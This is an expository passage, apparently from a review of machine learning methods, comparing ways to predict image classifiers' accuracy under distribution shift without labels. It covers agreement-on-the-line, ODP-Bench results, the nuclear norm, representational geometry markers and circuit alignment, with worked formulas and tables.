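Two networks agree on an image if they give it the same label, right or wrong. Measuring agreement takes no labels, and Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that it follows a pattern much like the one for accuracy. If networks' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line on the probit scale, the ID and OOD agreements of pairs of networks do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset. This gives a way to find the accuracy line without OOD labels:

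1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ID images.
2. For every pair of networks, measure the agreement on ID images and on unlabelled OOD images.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
4. Put each network's ID accuracy into the same formula, in place of the ID agreement, to predict its OOD accuracy.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of the ID images and 71.7% of the OOD images, and another pair agrees on 95% and 88.8%. On probit scales, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.1. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, the probit is 1.28, and 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.1 is about 0.925, so the predicted OOD accuracy is about 82%.

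This version, called ALine-S, gives the same prediction to any two networks with the same ID accuracy. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreements. For networks f and g, with every quantity on the probit scale, it assumes that

average OOD accuracy of f and g = OOD agreement + a × ( average ID accuracy of f and g − ID agreement )

Each pair of networks gives one such equation. Three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every OOD accuracy, using least squares if no exact solution exists. Suppose that two networks are both 90% accurate on ID images and agree on 90% of them. If they agree on only 80% of the OOD images, below the 82% on the line, the equation gives an average OOD accuracy of 80% too. ALine-D can therefore place a network above or below the line.

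| Shift | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error, ALine-D (points) | Average error, ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The two R² columns rise and fall together, which may be more useful than the predictions themselves, because a developer can plot agreement on unlabelled images. If the points scatter, ID accuracy is probably a poor way to choose a model for that shift. None of the other methods Baek and colleagues compared gives this warning. On the two shifts without a clear line, ALine-D had less than half of ATC's error, although plain average confidence did slightly better than both on iWildCam (4.5 points).

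The method can use the agreement between copies of one network, saved during training, instead of a large collection of networks. When Baek and colleagues did this with a ResNet, the predicted accuracy was off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The models must all be neural networks, however. Under simulated fog, random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods follow the same accuracy line as networks, but their agreement lines have different slopes and offsets.

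The impossibility result also applies to predictions based on agreement between networks. If the correct labels for cats and dogs were swapped, every network's accuracy would collapse, but their agreement wouldn't change. A more realistic danger is that the networks rely on the same misleading cue. For example, two networks that identify birds by the background would agree that a duck on grass is a hen.

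### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods that use unlabelled OOD images, testing them on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies, and called the method effective on that dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

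The table includes the four methods with the best overall results: ATC, agreement, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered. COTT measures how far the model's predictions are from the mix of labels in the ID data. For ImageNet-C, Yu and colleagues used only the highest severity.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Effective methods, of ten |
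|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 4 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
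| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Agreement and ATC did best on ImageNet-C, and agreement did best on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. But the ten methods did not include ID accuracy, which already ranks models very well on ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, so a high correlation there doesn't show that a method improves the ranking. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, included ID accuracy when they ranked 48 models on PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. ID accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with OOD accuracy, against 0.72 for ALine-D and 0.58 for ATC. Yu and colleagues got 0.91 for agreement on PACS with other models, so the comparison could come out differently for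 another set of models.

The last three datasets in the table test models only on a group that breaks a spurious correlation. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training data are women, but the test images show blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks are confidently wrong about such images. If so, the errors don't coincide with low confidence, whereas they do in Garg and colleagues' two-feature example.

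COTT has an additional problem because every test image in such a group has the same correct label. Even a perfect model's predictions would look nothing like the mix of labels in the ID data, so COTT would give it a bad score. To check whether using a single label also explained the other failures, Yu and colleagues took five methods that don't need varied labels and tested them on one PACS category at a time. The methods' correlations averaged between 0.64 and 0.79 across categories, so the spurious correlations are a more likely cause of those failures than the single label.

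Agreement can rank models well even where an older justification for using it fails. Earlier work had shown that two networks trained with different random seeds disagree about as often as they are wrong, provided that such networks are well calibrated as a group. Roughly, this means that 70% of the images to which they give a class an average probability of 70% belong to that class. Yu and colleagues found that calibration was poor on ImageNet-R and much worse on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches. Yet agreement had a higher rank correlation on RxRx1 (0.979) than on ImageNet-R (0.926). This makes sense for ALine, which requires only that the accuracy and agreement lines coincide. These results show that good calibration isn't necessary, but not when the lines will coincide.

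### Looking at the mix of answers

Only two methods passed 0.7 on Camelyon17, and both work differently from agreement and ATC. COT, which is COTT without a threshold, reached 0.80. The dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes are in a network's feature space, reached 0.75.

Deng and colleagues got a similar result with the nuclear norm, which combines confidence with variety. They put a model's probabilities in a table P with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. The score is

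score = ( sum of the singular values of P ) / √( min(n, k) × n )

The singular values measure how much the rows of the table vary in independent directions. For example, with four images and two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain about every image and assigns two to each class. It is 0.71 if the model is certain that all four belong to the same class, and 0.5 if it gives every image a 50% probability for each class. Average confidence would be 100% in the first two cases.

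On Camelyon17, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.77 with accuracy across 45 models, while ATC had 0.11. On CIFAR-10 images with severe Gaussian noise, another shift without a clear accuracy line, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.22. A likely reason is that failing models often give most images the same label. A tumour detector given a new stain might label nearly every patch healthy. Its confidence could stay high, but the mix of labels would be obviously wrong, because half the test patches contain tumour.

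But tumour patches won't make up half of a real hospital's data, and their true share may be unknown in advance. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm and similar scores became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. The success on Camelyon17 therefore depends partly on how its creators balanced the dataset.

Results also depend on which models are tested. On ImageNetV2, the nuclear norm's rank correlation was 0.94 in Deng and colleagues' study and 0.26 in Yu and colleagues', while ATC's was 0.99 in both. Differences in how the models were trained may explain this, though neither study tests it. Some training recipes deliberately make networks less confident, which would lower the nuclear norm even for an accurate network. ATC would be less affected because it sets a separate threshold for each network.

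These scores are more clearly useful for following one model across many test sets, where ID accuracy can't help because it stays the same. Deng and colleagues ran five networks on 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation images and compared each score with the true accuracy. The average R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm and 0.86 for ATC, which did badly on one network, ConvNeXt (0.41). A developer who has labelled results for some corruptions could use such a score to notice when a camera's images have become too poor for the model.

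### The shape of the classes inside a network

Until a developer has images from the new setting, they have only the ID data and the network to work with. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (March 2026) asked whether the way a network internally arranges its ID images predicts how well it will do in a new setting.

They recorded the values in the last layer before the classifier. Each image becomes a point, and the images of one class form a cloud. One simple measure of a cloud is its participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the cloud along its main directions, then

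participation ratio = ( sum of λᵢ )² / ( sum of λᵢ² )

This is 10 if the cloud varies equally in ten directions and 1 if it varies in only one.

The other main measures depend on how easy the clouds are to separate. Imagine projecting the clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions and checking whether a flat boundary can still separate them. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half of the time, and let P be the number of clouds. Then

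N = P × D / [ Ψ × (1 + 1/R²) ]

The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, with most weight on the points that matter for separating the classes. The effective radius R is the cloud's spread relative to the position of its centre. The effective utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low if the network has compressed the clouds more than is needed to separate them.

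Chou and colleagues trained ResNet, VGG, DenseNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet networks on CIFAR-10. They used two common training algorithms, SGD and AdamW, each with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks fitted over 99% of the training images, and their test accuracies were between 88% and 95%.

The out-of-distribution test was unusual because its images, from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, belonged to new classes. Chou and colleagues froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its features and measured that classifier's accuracy. Participation ratio, effective dimension and effective utility correlated strongly and positively with this accuracy across architectures and both training algorithms. In-distribution accuracy correlated with it only weakly and inconsistently.

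Networks with more compressed classes did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation. A network that maps all images of trucks to nearly the same point keeps little information that would help it tell a bus from a tram.

However, the result doesn't hold for corruptions. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, with the original classes and no retraining, ID accuracy was the best predictor, although it didn't always work. Their tests therefore gave no reason to replace ID accuracy with the geometric measures for the kind of shift in ImageNet-C.

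On new classes, effective dimension and utility do seem to add information beyond ID accuracy, since they distinguished networks with nearly the same test score. The PyTorch software library offers two sets of trained weights for many networks, and the newer set is more accurate on ImageNet. For 20 such pairs, Chou and colleagues used the two measures to predict which set would do better on nine other datasets, such as flowers, cars and skin lesions. They made a prediction only when one set had clearly higher effective dimension and utility, and chose that set.

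For one RegNet network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered accuracy on aircraft from 42.8% to 25.9%. The geometric rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover all 180 comparisons. We calculate about 32% for the same 126.

The contrast makes the geometric rule look better than it is. The rule selected the older weights for 13 of the 14 networks where it made a choice, and always selecting the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%) without any measurement. The rule's abstentions do seem somewhat informative, because on the other six networks the older and newer weights were each better in about half of the comparisons. Still, the newer weights come from different training recipes, which could have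 changed both the geometry and the accuracy on other datasets. A better test would use pairs in which the measures favour the newer weights about as often as the older ones.

### Comparing circuits

Banerjee and colleagues' own predictor, published in September 2026, also needs no data from the new setting. It relies on circuits, small sets of neurons and connections that produce a network's prediction for one class. If a network recognises dogs in photographs and paintings through the same circuit, it may recognise them in sketches too.

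For each class and each type of training image, Banerjee and colleagues extract a circuit. They then compare the circuits from two types of image, with similarities between 0 and 1. The circuit alignment score is

score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

If matching pairs, such as the two dog circuits, have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs, such as dog and guitar, average 0.3, the score is 0.5. Without the subtraction, a network that used one circuit for everything would get a perfect score.

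The 48 models on PACS came from combining four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on a type of image left out of training.

| Predictor | Needs unlabelled OOD images | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment | No | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ID accuracy | No | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
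| ALine-D | Yes | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ATC | Yes | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Circuit alignment beat ID accuracy by 0.14 to 0.17 on all three datasets, each of which contains images in several styles. This is the most direct evidence so far that measuring a network's internals can predict accuracy on new images of familiar classes better than ID accuracy does. There are two reasons for caution, though. The paper takes its "true" OOD accuracies from the DomainBed repository and doesn't make clear whether they belong to the same trained networks as the circuits. Standard training also gave the lowest accuracies in the collection, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that it matched the specialised methods when implemented carefully.

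Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes more reliable with more types of image. Let m be the true difference between two models' average scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one type of image to another. With M types of image, drawn at random,

P( wrong order ) ≤ σ² / ( M × m² )

This concerns the order of the models' circuit scores. To extend it to the order of their accuracies, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a more accurate model always has a higher score, which their experiments support but don't prove. The random draws are also an idealisation, since PACS leaves only three types of image for training. When they used a single type, the circuit scores' rank correlation with OOD accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, well below the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

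Internal measurements may be better at predicting how a model will behave than how often it will be right. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used them to predict behaviour on small language-type tasks, such as judging sequences of brackets. Several rules could fit the ID data equally well, and separately trained models learned different ones. The models' internal representations of ID data indicated which rule they would apply to unfamiliar sequences. An equivalent test for Camelyon17 would identify which detectors rely on stain colour before anyone tries them at a new hospital. Neither the geometric measures nor circuit alignment has had that test, although the three training hospitals would provide the separate image sources that circuit alignment needs.
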